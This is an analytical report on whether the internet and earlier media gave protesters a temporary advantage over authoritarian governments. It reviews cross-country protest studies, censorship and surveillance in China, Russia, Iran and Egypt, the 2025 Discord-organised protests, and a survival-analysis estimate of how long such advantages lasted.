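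An earlier paper by the same two political scientists, *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (Rød and Weidmann, 2015), found no effect of the internet on countries' movement towards democracy. It also found that regimes which tried to prevent any independent public debate were more likely to expand the internet, which fits Dragu and Lupu's argument that governments welcome technology that makes repression easier. The book *Autocracy and Resistance in the Internet Age* objects that much of this early research used data from before Facebook and Twitter became widespread.

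### Thirty years of cross-country data

If the internet helped challengers until governments adapted, its effect on protest should have weakened over time. Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, tested this in 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. They used the share of people online and the number of mobile subscriptions to predict the yearly number of anti-government protests of at least 50 people in each country, adjusting for population, income per person and the share of young people.

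One study found that protests in non-democracies increased as more people went online from 1990 to 2010. In a country halfway along the study's scale of democracy, 1% more internet users was associated with about 0.3 more protests a year. From 2011 to 2020, the study found no effect in any kind of country. It divides the periods at 2010 because the 2009 protests in Iran and the Arab uprisings that followed alarmed other autocrats. Using 2009 or 2011 instead gave the same results.

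This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a window that opened and then closed. It also helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. The political scientist Kris Ruijgrok studied more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that the internet increased protest in autocracies. Most of those years fell in the earlier period, whereas Weidmann and Rød started in 2005. Ruijgrok also counted internet users, while Weidmann and Rød counted addresses.

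Mobile phones follow a different pattern. From 2011 to 2020, more mobile subscriptions were still associated with slightly more protests in non-democracies. In their abstract, Kuznetsova and Tolbert report a similar increase for the years before 2010, but their detailed results show no reliable effect in non-democracies, which they attribute to the small number of phones there at the time.

The internet's effect may also have disappeared because early users were probably younger and more interested in politics than those who joined after 2010, so each new user added less to protest. Kuznetsova and Tolbert also found that government censorship made little difference to the effect of access on protest. They suggest that propaganda and distraction had more influence, but they did not test this.

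Christensen and Groshek (2019) studied 162 countries from 1995 to 2012 in *Emerging media, political protests, and government repression in autocracies and democracies*. They found that more internet and mobile phone use was associated with more protests and more purges, in which governments jailed or killed political opponents. Their method cannot show causation, but Dragu and Lupu's model predicts this combination.

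### More revolutions, but fewer successful campaigns

In *Information and Revolution*, a working paper for the V-Dem project, which rates democracy around the world, Wilson (2017) counted how often revolutions overthrew authoritarian governments. On average, about one in 51 authoritarian governments (2%) fell to a revolution each year from 1971 to 1999, compared with about one in 22 (4.5%) from 2000 to 2013.

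The internet may not have caused this increase, because much else changed between the two periods. More autocracies were holding elections, and a rigged election gives protesters a grievance and a date to organise around, as it did in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. Food prices rose sharply in 2007–2008 and again in 2010–2011. Revolutions also tend to set off others nearby, so the Arab uprisings of 2011 were not independent cases, and one such wave can considerably raise the average for a short period. Such waves also happened before the internet, as in eastern Europe in 1989.

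Wilson compares the technical skills of the population with those of the regime, a measure V-Dem calls "relative technical literacy", rather than looking only at internet access. Skilled citizens can organise more easily, while skilled officials can monitor them and find out what they want. His data since 2000 fit this pattern. The idea resembles Schneier's, but Wilson measures the gap in skill directly instead of assuming that officials learn late. Populations with more technical skill are usually also richer and better educated, so the effect of skill is hard to isolate.

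The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found that nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence have succeeded less often since about 2010. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that more than 40% achieved their aim in every decade from the 1960s until about 2010, with a peak of 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 the rate had been below 34%. Max Fisher reported in *The New York Times* in 2022 that Chenoweth's figures for the early 2020s suggested a rate of about one in six, though that estimate covers only a few years.

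Wilson's and Chenoweth's results can both be true, because more campaigns began in the 2010s than in any other decade since 1900. If the number of attempts rises faster than the success rate falls, there will be more revolutions. A technology that makes protests easier to start but no easier to win would produce this pattern.

Chenoweth offers several explanations for the falling success rate, and most do not depend on new technology. Campaigns had become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. They relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, which put more pressure on a government. More of them had violent fringes, which can frighten off supporters. Governments had also learned to divide movements without shooting at crowds.

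The internet may be connected to some of these changes. Organisers who can fill a square within days have less reason to spend years building the unions and local branches that a long strike requires. Many of the movements of 2019, including those in Hong Kong, Chile and Lebanon, had no prominent leaders. Sakor and colleagues point out that police could not stop these movements by arresting a few people, but that nobody could negotiate for them either.

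Armed rebellions also succeeded less often, in only 8% of cases since 2010, so something broader than protest tactics must be involved. Perhaps the weakest regimes had already fallen, leaving challengers to face stronger ones.

### The youth protests of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, young people in several countries organised large protests on Discord, a chat platform launched in 2015 mainly for people who play video games. A Discord "server" is a set of chat rooms that can hold hundreds of thousands of members. The protests may be a sign that challengers still had an advantage online, although the cross-country data, which stop in 2020, might suggest it was over.

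On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet companies to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord, because their owners had not registered with the authorities. Young Nepalis were already sharing videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with ordinary incomes. On 8 September thousands of them marched in Kathmandu, and police shot dead at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day after crowds set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in all.

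Protesters then used a Discord server with more than 100,000 members to debate who should lead the country. They favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, although only several thousand members voted in the final poll. After talks that also involved the army, the president appointed her interim prime minister on 12 September and called an election for March 2026.

Protests elsewhere ended differently. In Morocco, a Discord server called GenZ 212 grew from a few thousand members to more than 100,000 within days in late September, as young people demanded spending on hospitals and schools instead of football stadiums. The government stayed in office and promised more money for both, while prosecutors charged many protesters. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September. The president fled in October after an army unit sided with the crowds, and the army took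 power. In January 2026, Iran's government cut off the internet during nationwide protests, and its forces killed thousands of people.

Challengers in these cases could still use online platforms to bring out large numbers of people, but it is unclear how much the platforms added. Nepal had high youth unemployment, and the police killings on 8 September might have brought down the government without Discord. In Nepal and Madagascar, the army's choices were decisive, as they had been in Iran in 1979.

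### Does each new platform open a new window?

If governments learn to control one platform, challengers might move to another and gain a new advantage that lasts until officials catch up again. Schneier's description of the contest as cyclic points that way. The dates of the best-known cases give some idea of how such windows open:

| Case | Available to outsiders | First large use by challengers |
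|---|---|---|
| Text messages, Philippines | Mid-1990s | January 2001 |
| Online news, Malaysia | 1999 | 2008 |
| Facebook, Egypt | 2006 | January 2011 |
| VK, Russia | 2006 | December 2011 |
| Discord, Nepal and Morocco | 2015 | September 2025 |

Challengers took four to ten years to make large-scale use of each medium, and the time did not shorten. Discord was not new either when they took it up. It was useful because their age group already used it and officials had probably paid it less attention than Facebook.

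Once the protests began, events moved much faster than in Russia or Malaysia, and Oli resigned five days after ordering the ban. In the model of adoption above, when challengers adopt a tool almost instantly, the window lasts about as long as the incumbent takes to adopt it too. That could be very short on an open Discord server, which police can join as easily as students. A new platform may then give challengers only weeks of surprise, which was enough to change the government in Nepal but not in Morocco.

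The averages from Kuznetsova and Tolbert fit this reading, because challengers could have succeeded briefly in a few countries even if internet access had no overall effect after 2010. The averages fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that angry young people use whichever platform they already have. The two explanations imply different numbers of windows. If each platform is a separate technology, the internet produced many short windows, some lasting only weeks. If group messaging by phone is one technology, it has had a single window, which opened around 2001 and was still partly open in some countries in 2025.

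## How governments learned to control the internet

Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that wider internet access no longer increased protest in non-democracies after 2010. China's government had begun building controls long before then. In February 1996 its cabinet ordered all international internet traffic to pass through approved gateways. Late the next year, the first official survey counted only 620,000 users in a country of more than 1.2 billion people. Egypt and Russia built their most effective controls only after mass protests in their capitals.

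### Filtering foreign websites

In *filtering*, officials give network operators a list of forbidden addresses and words. Equipment on the operators' lines compares each request with the list and drops or misdirects any that match. The operators need less equipment if only a few lines cross the border, so China's 1996 order made filtering much easier. Chinese police began a national control system called the Golden Shield Project in 1998. Its filter for foreign websites, the Great Firewall, has operated since 2003, according to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). At the time of the study, the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites and nine of the 20 most popular news sites, including the BBC and *The New York Times*.

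Anyone in China can get round the firewall with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a computer abroad. In 2015 Chinese users could choose from more than a dozen such tools, which cost up to $25 a month.

To test what students would do with free uncensored internet access, Chen and Yang recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and randomly chose which of them would receive it for 18 months. They also gave some of the students with access small incentives to visit Western news sites over four months.

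Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites. After the incentives stopped, the students who had received them still spent 435% more time on foreign news sites, and about 23% later paid to keep their access. They also became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. The researchers ranked all the students by their knowledge and attitudes, and the typical student with both access and incentives moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

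Little of what these students learned spread to others. If one student read about a censored event on foreign news sites, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang estimated from this that the firewall would survive even if many more students had free access, because few would look for censored news. If every student also received the incentives, however, enough of them would look for it to inform the whole student population.

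A sudden block can create that demand. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. Many Instagram users then obtained VPNs and visited other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, uses this episode to challenge the assumption that citizens respond passively to censorship. A government can avoid this problem by blocking sites before they become popular, so China had an advantage over governments that started blocking later.

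### Making websites delete their users' posts

A firewall does not stop citizens from writing to one another on domestic websites, so China also makes the companies that run those sites answerable for what users post, a rule known as *platform liability*. Officials tell a company which subjects to suppress, and can fine it or close it if it doesn't comply. The company then employs people, up to 1,000 at a single site, to read and delete posts. The English crown had a similar arrangement with the Stationers' Company, whose members policed printing partly to protect their own business.

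Chinese social media in 2011 consisted of hundreds of local sites, which in Edmond's model should make control harder. The government reduced this difficulty by making the companies liable for content on their sites, which shifted most of the work of censorship to them.

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) measured what the censors removed. In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, usually before a censor had read them, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. A deleted post often left a notice behind, so the researchers could distinguish censorship from a technical fault.

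About 13% of posts disappeared, most of them within a day. Automatic filters blocked other posts before they appeared, but users learned to get past the filters. For example, they mocked the official slogan of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese. Human censors recognised such jokes and deleted them.

The researchers identified 87 sudden surges of discussion and classified the event behind each one. They then compared the percentage of posts deleted during the surge with the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times:

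| Event behind the surge | Average change in the share of posts deleted |
|---|---|
| Protests and other events that might lead people to gather | +27 points |
| Government policy | −1 point |
| Other news | −4 points |

Censors deleted posts about possible gatherings whether they supported or criticised the government. After Japan's nuclear accident in March 2011, a rumour that iodine in salt protected against radiation set off panic buying of salt in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted most of the discussion, although it had nothing to do with politics. In Enikolopov and colleagues' terms, the censors attacked the collective action channel and left much of the information channel open.

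Other researchers dispute how tolerant the censors were of criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, note that the government had itself invited comments on some of the policies that people criticised freely. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective action explanation with research arguing that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The 2011 data cannot show what people were too afraid to write, but they show that censors deleted posts quickly and concentrated on those about possible gatherings. Any rival explanation has to account for this pattern.

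### What the government gained from Weibo

In July 2009, after ethnic riots in the western city of Urumqi, China blocked Twitter and Facebook and closed most domestic microblogs. Sina, a large Chinese internet company, launched its own microblog, Weibo, the next month. China had 63 million microblog users at the end of 2010 and 195 million by the middle of 2011.

Weibo's first major political test came on 23 July 2011, when two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Users posted millions of messages, many accusing officials of hiding evidence by burying part of a train. The government had closed the earlier microblogs, but it left Weibo open.

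Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, looked for ways the government might benefit from allowing this freedom. They studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that mentioned protests or accused officials of corruption. Users who wrote about these subjects kept posting about as much as everyone else, so the authorities did not seem to be closing their accounts on a large scale.

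One benefit was *monitoring*, which let officials search what people wrote and act before a crowd formed. In May 2013, residents of Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. Local officials saw the call and made that weekend a working one, with compulsory school attendance. Only a few hundred people demonstrated, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. Comparing two cities cannot prove that the officials' response made the difference, but this is unusually direct evidence of a government benefiting from the internet.

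Qin and colleagues also tested how well a crude warning system would have worked from 2010 to 2012. It would have raised an alarm whenever anyone in a given area posted one of the chosen keywords. The alarm would have gone off the day before 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations. It would also have gone off on almost a third of all days, usually falsely, so officials would have had to read the posts. For strikes, the researchers estimated that this would take 2,080 hours for the whole country over the three years, or about one person's working year.

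Another benefit was information about local officials, who control the local press and can hide their failings from Beijing. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who later faced corruption charges with 480 similar officials who did not. In the months before the charges, the first group appeared in an average of 3.9 Weibo posts mentioning corruption, against 0.4 for the second. But investigating everyone with at least one such post would have been only slightly better than picking names at random. Of the 192 officials with such a post, 67 (35%) later faced charges, compared with 29% of all 680 officials.

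The government also used Weibo for *flooding*, in which officials or paid commenters publish so much favourable or distracting material that critical posts attract less attention. Qin and colleagues estimate that 600,000 accounts openly linked to the government wrote 4% of all Weibo posts on political and economic issues. King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a district propaganda office to study government employees who posted as ordinary users. They estimated in 2017 that such employees wrote about 448 million posts a year across China, most of which praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics.

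### The arrests of 2013

The Chinese government had legal control of Weibo before it had effective control. In March 2012 the authorities told microblog companies to collect their users' real names, but three years later the companies had still not fully complied. Xiao Qiang writes in *President Xi's Surveillance State* (2019) that Xi Jinping, who became Communist Party leader in November 2012, made control of information a priority.

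The government then turned to Weibo's most prominent users. In August 2013 police detained Charles Xue, an investor with about 12 million followers, on suspicion of hiring prostitutes. State television showed him in custody, expressing regret for posting irresponsibly. In September China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for up to three years for a defamatory post that 500 others shared or 5,000 viewed. The ruling put the users with the largest audiences at the greatest risk.

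Weibo lost almost 28 million users in 2013. The arrests may explain only part of the fall, because many people were moving to WeChat, a messaging service where most conversations take place in private groups. Autumn 2013 is still the best date for when the government first gained effective control of Weibo, about two years after the train crash.

Protests continued after that, and Qin and colleagues found in their later study that Weibo still helped them spread. The government had accepted some local unrest in exchange for information and made it much harder for any one critic to address the whole country.

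### From broad benefits to targeted repression

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell loyal citizens from secret opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by paying for schools and roads. Once surveillance identifies the most determined opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties that had installed digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists, and provide fewer public goods. The incumbent therefore gained partly at the expense of people who had never opposed it.

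However, surveillance can reduce support for a government once people notice it. *Knowing Is Disturbing* reports a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China. People who read about the government's digital controls became less supportive of those controls, especially if they thought the surveillance was aimed at them personally.

Syria monitored internet users in a much more violent setting. Security officers could use the passwords collected through forged Facebook certificates in May 2011 to read people's messages and find their friends.

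In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes studied killings by the Syrian government as the uprising became a civil war. She used software to classify more than 60,000 records of people killed, separating killings of chosen individuals from indiscriminate ones, and compared them with internet access in different parts of the country. A larger share of the killings were targeted where access was better. Her earlier study, *Pulling the Plug* (2015), found that government killings increased during internet blackouts.

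The government decided which areas had internet access, so it may have cut off places it already planned to bombard. Gohdes's results therefore do not prove that access changed how the government killed people. But they fit Xu's argument, since a government has a reason to leave its opponents connected if it can read their messages.

### Egypt's shutdown of January 2011

In a *shutdown*, officials order network companies to stop carrying traffic, either nationwide or in one region, so they need no list of forbidden subjects. The companies comply because they depend on government licences. In Egypt, a 2003 telecommunications law already gave the state the power to issue such orders.

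Protests began in Cairo on 25 January 2011, and the government blocked Twitter and then Facebook. Soon after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers withdrew the routing information that other networks use to reach them. Within about an hour, most of Egypt was cut off from the global internet. One small provider that served the stock exchange stayed connected until 31 January. The mobile phone companies also suspended calls for a day.

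The shutdown did not stop huge crowds from coming out on 28 January, and it gave people who could no longer follow events from home a reason to go and look. The government restored access on 2 February, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned nine days later. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at about $90 million.

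This report counts a restriction as working control only if challengers fail to recover within a year, and Egypt had no such control in 2011. Its challengers won, as Khomeini's supporters had in Iran, so we can give only a minimum length for the period when the internet favoured them. In 2013 the army removed the elected president who had followed Mubarak. The new government began blocking independent news sites in May 2017 and had blocked hundreds within about a year. A 2018 law then let regulators treat any personal account with more than 5,000 followers as a media outlet.

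### Russia after the protests of 2011 and 2012

By 2000 Russia required internet providers to install equipment that gave the security service, the FSB, direct access to their traffic. The government did little to restrict what Russians could read until the protests after the election of December 2011. A law that took effect in November 2012 created a blacklist of websites that providers had to block, officially to protect children. From February 2014 prosecutors could, without going to court, add sites that called for unauthorised protests. The next month they blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

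The government gained influence over VK in the same period. Pavel Durov said the FSB had demanded data on the organisers of protests in Ukraine and that he had refused. He sold his shares and lost his position as head of the company in April 2014, and businessmen on good terms with the Kremlin took control. The government therefore gained working control of VK a little over two years after its first large use.

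Challengers moved to foreign platforms, which were harder to control. In April 2018 Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram. The regulator blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which Telegram was using to hide its traffic, and disrupted shops and banks. Telegram kept working, and the government abandoned the ban in 2020. In January 2021 Navalny's film about a palace allegedly built for Putin had more than 100 million views on YouTube, and people protested in more than a hundred cities.

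By then the state was installing its own filtering equipment on operators' networks under a 2019 law. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram within weeks, and made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. If VK counts as a separate technology, it stopped favouring challengers in 2014. The wider Russian internet remained useful for large protests until about 2022.

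Since then the government has made shutdowns easier to sustain. Freedom House's latest annual assessment, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), describes a register of services that providers should keep running when they cut off everything else. The register, introduced in September 2025, includes state media, VK and the state messaging service Max. A law of February 2026 lets the FSB order a shutdown whenever the president issues a decree. Moscow had a 19-day mobile internet shutdown the next month. But users reported that even sites on the register stopped working during restrictions in May.

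### Iran's divided internet

Iran required internet providers to filter websites from 2001, eight years before protesters used the internet on a large scale. In June 2009 the government slowed connections, and the Revolutionary Guards published photographs of demonstrators on a website they ran and asked readers to identify them. The protests ended in February 2010, and challengers did not organise on a comparable scale for several years.

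The government's control then lapsed, and Telegram, which had about 40 million Iranian users, helped to spread protests across the country at the end of 2017. Iran banned Telegram in 2018, but many people kept using it through VPNs. The government cut off almost all international internet traffic for about a week during protests in November 2019, and blocked Instagram and WhatsApp in September 2022, when a young woman's death in custody set off new protests.

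In January 2026, when people again organised partly through social media, Iran's government shut down the internet almost completely for 20 days while its forces killed thousands and imprisoned around 50,000. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following month, and most Iranians then lost internet access for about 88 days. Vesteinsson calls this the longest nationwide shutdown in the 16 years of Freedom House's internet reports.

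Shutdowns are expensive for the governments that order them, which is why Britain's Home Secretary hesitated to seize the whole telegraph network in 1848. Iran has reduced the cost with a national network that can keep domestic services running while foreign connections are down. By May 2026 phone companies were also selling "Internet Pro" packages with global access, at five times the normal price, to customers who agreed to surveillance. This let businesses and well-connected people back onto the global internet while almost everyone else remained cut off from it.

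It is too early to say whether Iran has regained lasting control, because less than a year has passed since the January protests. The shootings and arrests would have discouraged protest even without a shutdown.

### How governments learn from one another

A government may not need years to learn to control the internet if it has seen other governments fall or can buy a finished system. In February 2011, anonymous messages online called for a Chinese "Jasmine Revolution", named after Tunisia's uprising. Chinese censors blocked the word "jasmine" within days, and police detained dozens of activists, who had done nothing on the scale of the mass protests in Tunis.

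Imported equipment is the best-documented form of copying. In 2011 Syria was filtering its internet with machines made by the American company Blue Coat and supplied through a distributor in Dubai despite US sanctions. An Italian company, Area, was installing a much larger monitoring system when the uprising began, and withdrew after Bloomberg reported on the project that November. Buying equipment did not entirely remove Syria's delay in controlling the internet, because the most ambitious system was unfinished when the government needed it.

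China now exports complete systems for controlling the internet. Documents leaked in September 2025 showed that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, had supplied filtering and monitoring equipment to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The company has links to Fang Binxing, who designed much of the Great Firewall.

Governments also share training and legal ideas. In 2018 Freedom House found that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it assessed had attended Chinese seminars on managing new media or information. That year Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Democracies supply models too. Australia began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in December 2025, and Turkey's parliament passed its own restrictions for children under 15 the following April. The Turkish bill would check ages only through the government's identity system,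 which would tie every account to a real name in a country that regularly jails people for what they post.

This evidence suggests the delay is getting shorter, but it does not measure by how much. China took seven years to go from its first rules on international traffic to a working national filter. Kyrgyzstan nationalised a telecommunications company in July 2025 and ordered every provider to send its international traffic through that company from August. Myanmar's army blocked Facebook within three days of seizing power on 1 February 2021. But these are all conspicuous cases, and a government that buys equipment may simply be more determined to repress. A fair test would compare how long governments with and without foreign help took to gain working control after a first large protest. Copying a ban is not enough, since Nepal's government fell in 2025 because of the anger its ban provoked.

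### Shutdowns and internet freedom in the latest figures

*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. It counts blocking a major platform as a shutdown, as well as cutting the whole network. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Iran 11. At the start of 2026, 75 shutdowns were still in force, up from 54 a year earlier. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases, which means much of the increase has little to do with peaceful protest.

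The totals are rough, partly because a brief block of one app counts as much as a regional blackout that lasts for years. The coalition that helps collect the data has also grown from about 70 organisations in 2016 to 366 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*), so it may now notice more shutdowns. The count for Russia is certainly too low. Access Now lists 17 domestic shutdowns there for 2025 but says the true number was in the hundreds or thousands.

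Freedom House scores countries on 21 questions about internet access, censorship and users' rights. In the year to May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in eight, making it the 16th consecutive year of global decline. The previous edition, *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Freedom House, 2025), recorded 27 declines and 17 improvements among 72 countries. Freedom House left out 34 countries this time, so the higher proportion of declines is not evidence of a trend. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that the index rates as free.

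The improvements show that control can also weaken, as it did in England in 1695. Bangladesh improved more than any other country for the second year running, after an uprising removed its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. It had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. But the interim government banned Hasina's party from the next election, and more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges.

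### Whether control is ever complete

People still get round controls in every country described here. They use VPNs, Tor (a network that hides who is connecting to what), smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, and apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper. Videos spread faster than censors could remove them, and some users sent footage through VPNs to a Twitter account abroad, which published it for viewers inside China. The government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, although the economic cost and the spread of the virus also pushed it to do so.

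Governments have started to attack these tools directly. TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* (2025) reports that 21 of the 72 countries Freedom House assessed that year had tried to block VPNs or similar services over five years. Iran jammed Starlink's signals in 2026. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before. The United States, long a major supporter of anti-censorship tools, cut much of its funding for their developers.

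Governments never gained complete control of the internet, but they do not need complete control to capture it. Schneier argued that experts can go on evading control long after ordinary users have lost their advantage. Without incentives, hardly any of the students in Chen and Yang's study looked at blocked news, even when access was free.

The stronger objection to treating capture as permanent is that challengers in Iran and China organised large protests years after the government seemed to have won. In Iran this happened at least four times between 2017 and 2026. A single closing date for such a country therefore marks only the end of its first window, and later windows need their own dates.

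### The dates for each country

The dates for a first measured gain are the least certain. For Russia, the emails leaked in 2012 do not show that the paid comments worked. Where a country has two rows, the first covers the internet as a whole and the second covers a single platform, counted as a separate technology.

| Case | Available to outsiders | First large use by challengers | First legal control | First working control | First measured gain |
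|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, internet | 1995 | 2003 (Sun Zhigang petitions) | 1996 | 2011–2013 | May 2013 |
| China, Weibo | August 2009 | July 2011 | March 2012 | Autumn 2013 | May 2013 |
| Egypt | Mid-1990s | January 2011 | 2003 | 2017, under a later government | No clear date |
| Syria | Around 2000 | March 2011 | 2007 at the latest | No clear date | May 2011 |
| Russia, internet | Early 1990s | December 2011 | 2000 (monitoring), 2012 (blocking) | 2022 | No clear date |
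| Russia, VK | 2006 | December 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | No clear date |
| Iran | Mid-1990s | June 2009 | 2001 | February 2010, lapsed by December 2017 | 2009 |

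## Turning the cases into an estimate

Iran's government took about eight months to regain control of the internet after the 2009 protests. Venice took 12, 42 or 90 years to control its presses, depending on when the count starts. An estimate of how long challengers keep their lead has to combine cases this different, so it needs explicit counting rules.

### Fifteen cases in one table

The table covers fifteen combinations of a medium and a place. It counts each country's internet once, so it leaves out Weibo and VK, which serve as a test below. It also omits Discord, text messages in the Philippines and online news in Malaysia, because those cases have no closing date.

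Where a date is a range, the calculation uses the earliest year. A window ends at the first working control or the first measured gain, whichever came earlier, except in printing, where only working control counts. A plus sign marks a right-censored case, in which the challengers won before the authorities gained control. A negative number means the law came before challengers used the medium on a large scale.

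| Case | Available | First large use | First law | Window ends | Years, availability to end | Years, large use to end | Years, large use to first law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, German cities | 1450 | 1517 | 1479 | 1555, challengers won | 105+ | 38+ | −38 |
| Printing, Venice | 1469 | 1517 (assumed) | 1547 | 1559 | 90 | 42 | 30 |
| Printing, England | 1476 | 1526 | 1529 | 1557 | 81 | 31 | 3 |
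| Printing, Spain | 1470s | None | 1502 | No window | – | – | – |
| Printing, Ottoman Empire | 1727 | None | Disputed | No window | – | – | – |
| Telegraph, Britain | 1846 | None | 1844 | No window | – | – | – |
| Telegraph, France | 1851 | None | 1837 | No window | – | – | – |
| Radio, Germany | 1923 | None | 1908 | No window | – | – | – |
| Radio, United States | 1920 | 1930 | 1912 | 1940 | 20 | 10 | −18 |
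| Cassettes, Iran | 1970 | Late 1977 | No clear date | February 1979, challengers won | 9+ | 1+ | – |
| Internet, China | 1995 | 2003 | 1996 | 2011 | 16 | 8 | −7 |
| Internet, Egypt | About 1995 | January 2011 | 2003 | February 2011, challengers won | 16+ | 0.05+ | −8 |
| Internet, Syria | About 2000 | March 2011 | 2007 | May 2011 | 11 | 0.2 | −4 |
| Internet, Russia | Early 1990s | December 2011 | 2000 | 2022 | About 30 | 10 | −11 |
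| Internet, Iran | About 1995 | June 2009 | 2001 | February 2010 | 15 | 0.7 | −8 |

Counting from when a medium became available gives the longest windows, but it includes years in which no challenger used the medium. If applied to every row, this method would give the British telegraph a two-year window, although the Chartists never used the telegraph.

Ending the window at the first law works even worse. In seven of the ten cases with a window, the law came before the first large use, often by many years, so the window would have closed before it opened. Only Venice and England would have windows of positive length. In the rest of this section, window lengths therefore run from first large use to the end of the window, unless otherwise noted.

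### Three lengths for one city

Venice has the clearest closing date of any printing case, because Comino and colleagues date the effect of censorship there to 1559, but it has three plausible opening dates.

Starting with Venice's first press in 1469 gives a window of 90 years. For more than half of that time there was no Reformation, so the figure mostly measures how long printers worked without anyone wanting to stop them. The main calculation instead starts with Luther's theses in 1517, which gives 42 years. This is generous, because Luther's readers in Venice never formed a mass movement, and a strict reading of "first large use" would give Venice no window at all.

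Counting from the Venetian Inquisition in 1547 gives 12 years between the government's decision to censor and effective censorship. Of the three figures, this is the closest to the delay Schneier had in mind, since he was writing about how slowly institutions learn. Even so, part of the delay came from negotiation between the government and its publishers.

The length of the Venetian case varies more than sevenfold with the choice of starting point, and different starting points suit different questions. A would-be reformer in 1520 would have cared about the 42 years, while an official planning to censor would have cared about the 12.

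### How often a window opened

Ten of the fifteen cases (67%) had a window. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%, the standard 95% interval for a proportion. Four of the five media had a window in at least one case, the exception being the telegraph.

The 67% is probably too high because the five internet cases, all of which had a window, were included for their large protests. A list of every country that had the internet by 2010 would include many where no protest grew large enough to give a first date.

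### The Kaplan–Meier method

Three of the ten windows ended because the challengers won. For example, we know that the shah had not learned to stop Khomeini's cassettes after a little over a year, but not how long he would have needed. Averaging only the other seven windows would lose this information and give 14.6 years, which is too low because it leaves out the German cities' 38 years.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method. It splits time at each death and calculates the share of patients still under observation who survived that moment. Multiplying the shares up to a given date gives the chance of surviving to that date. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* illustrates this with a patient in intensive care, whose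 chance of surviving three days is the chance of surviving the first day, times the chance of surviving the second after the first, times the chance of surviving the third after the second. Patients who leave the study count until the day they leave.

Here the "patients" are windows and a "death" is a capture. Egypt leaves the calculation after less than a month, so nine windows remain when Syria's closes at 0.2 years, and eight of them stay open past that point. The cassettes leave the calculation after a year and the German cities after 38 years.

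| Years since the window opened | Windows still under observation | Windows that closed | Share that stayed open | Estimated share open after this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Syria) | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 0.7 (Iran, internet) | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 78% |
| 8 (China) | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 65% |
| 10 (Russia, American radio) | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 39% |
| 31 (England) | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 26% |
| 42 (Venice) | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

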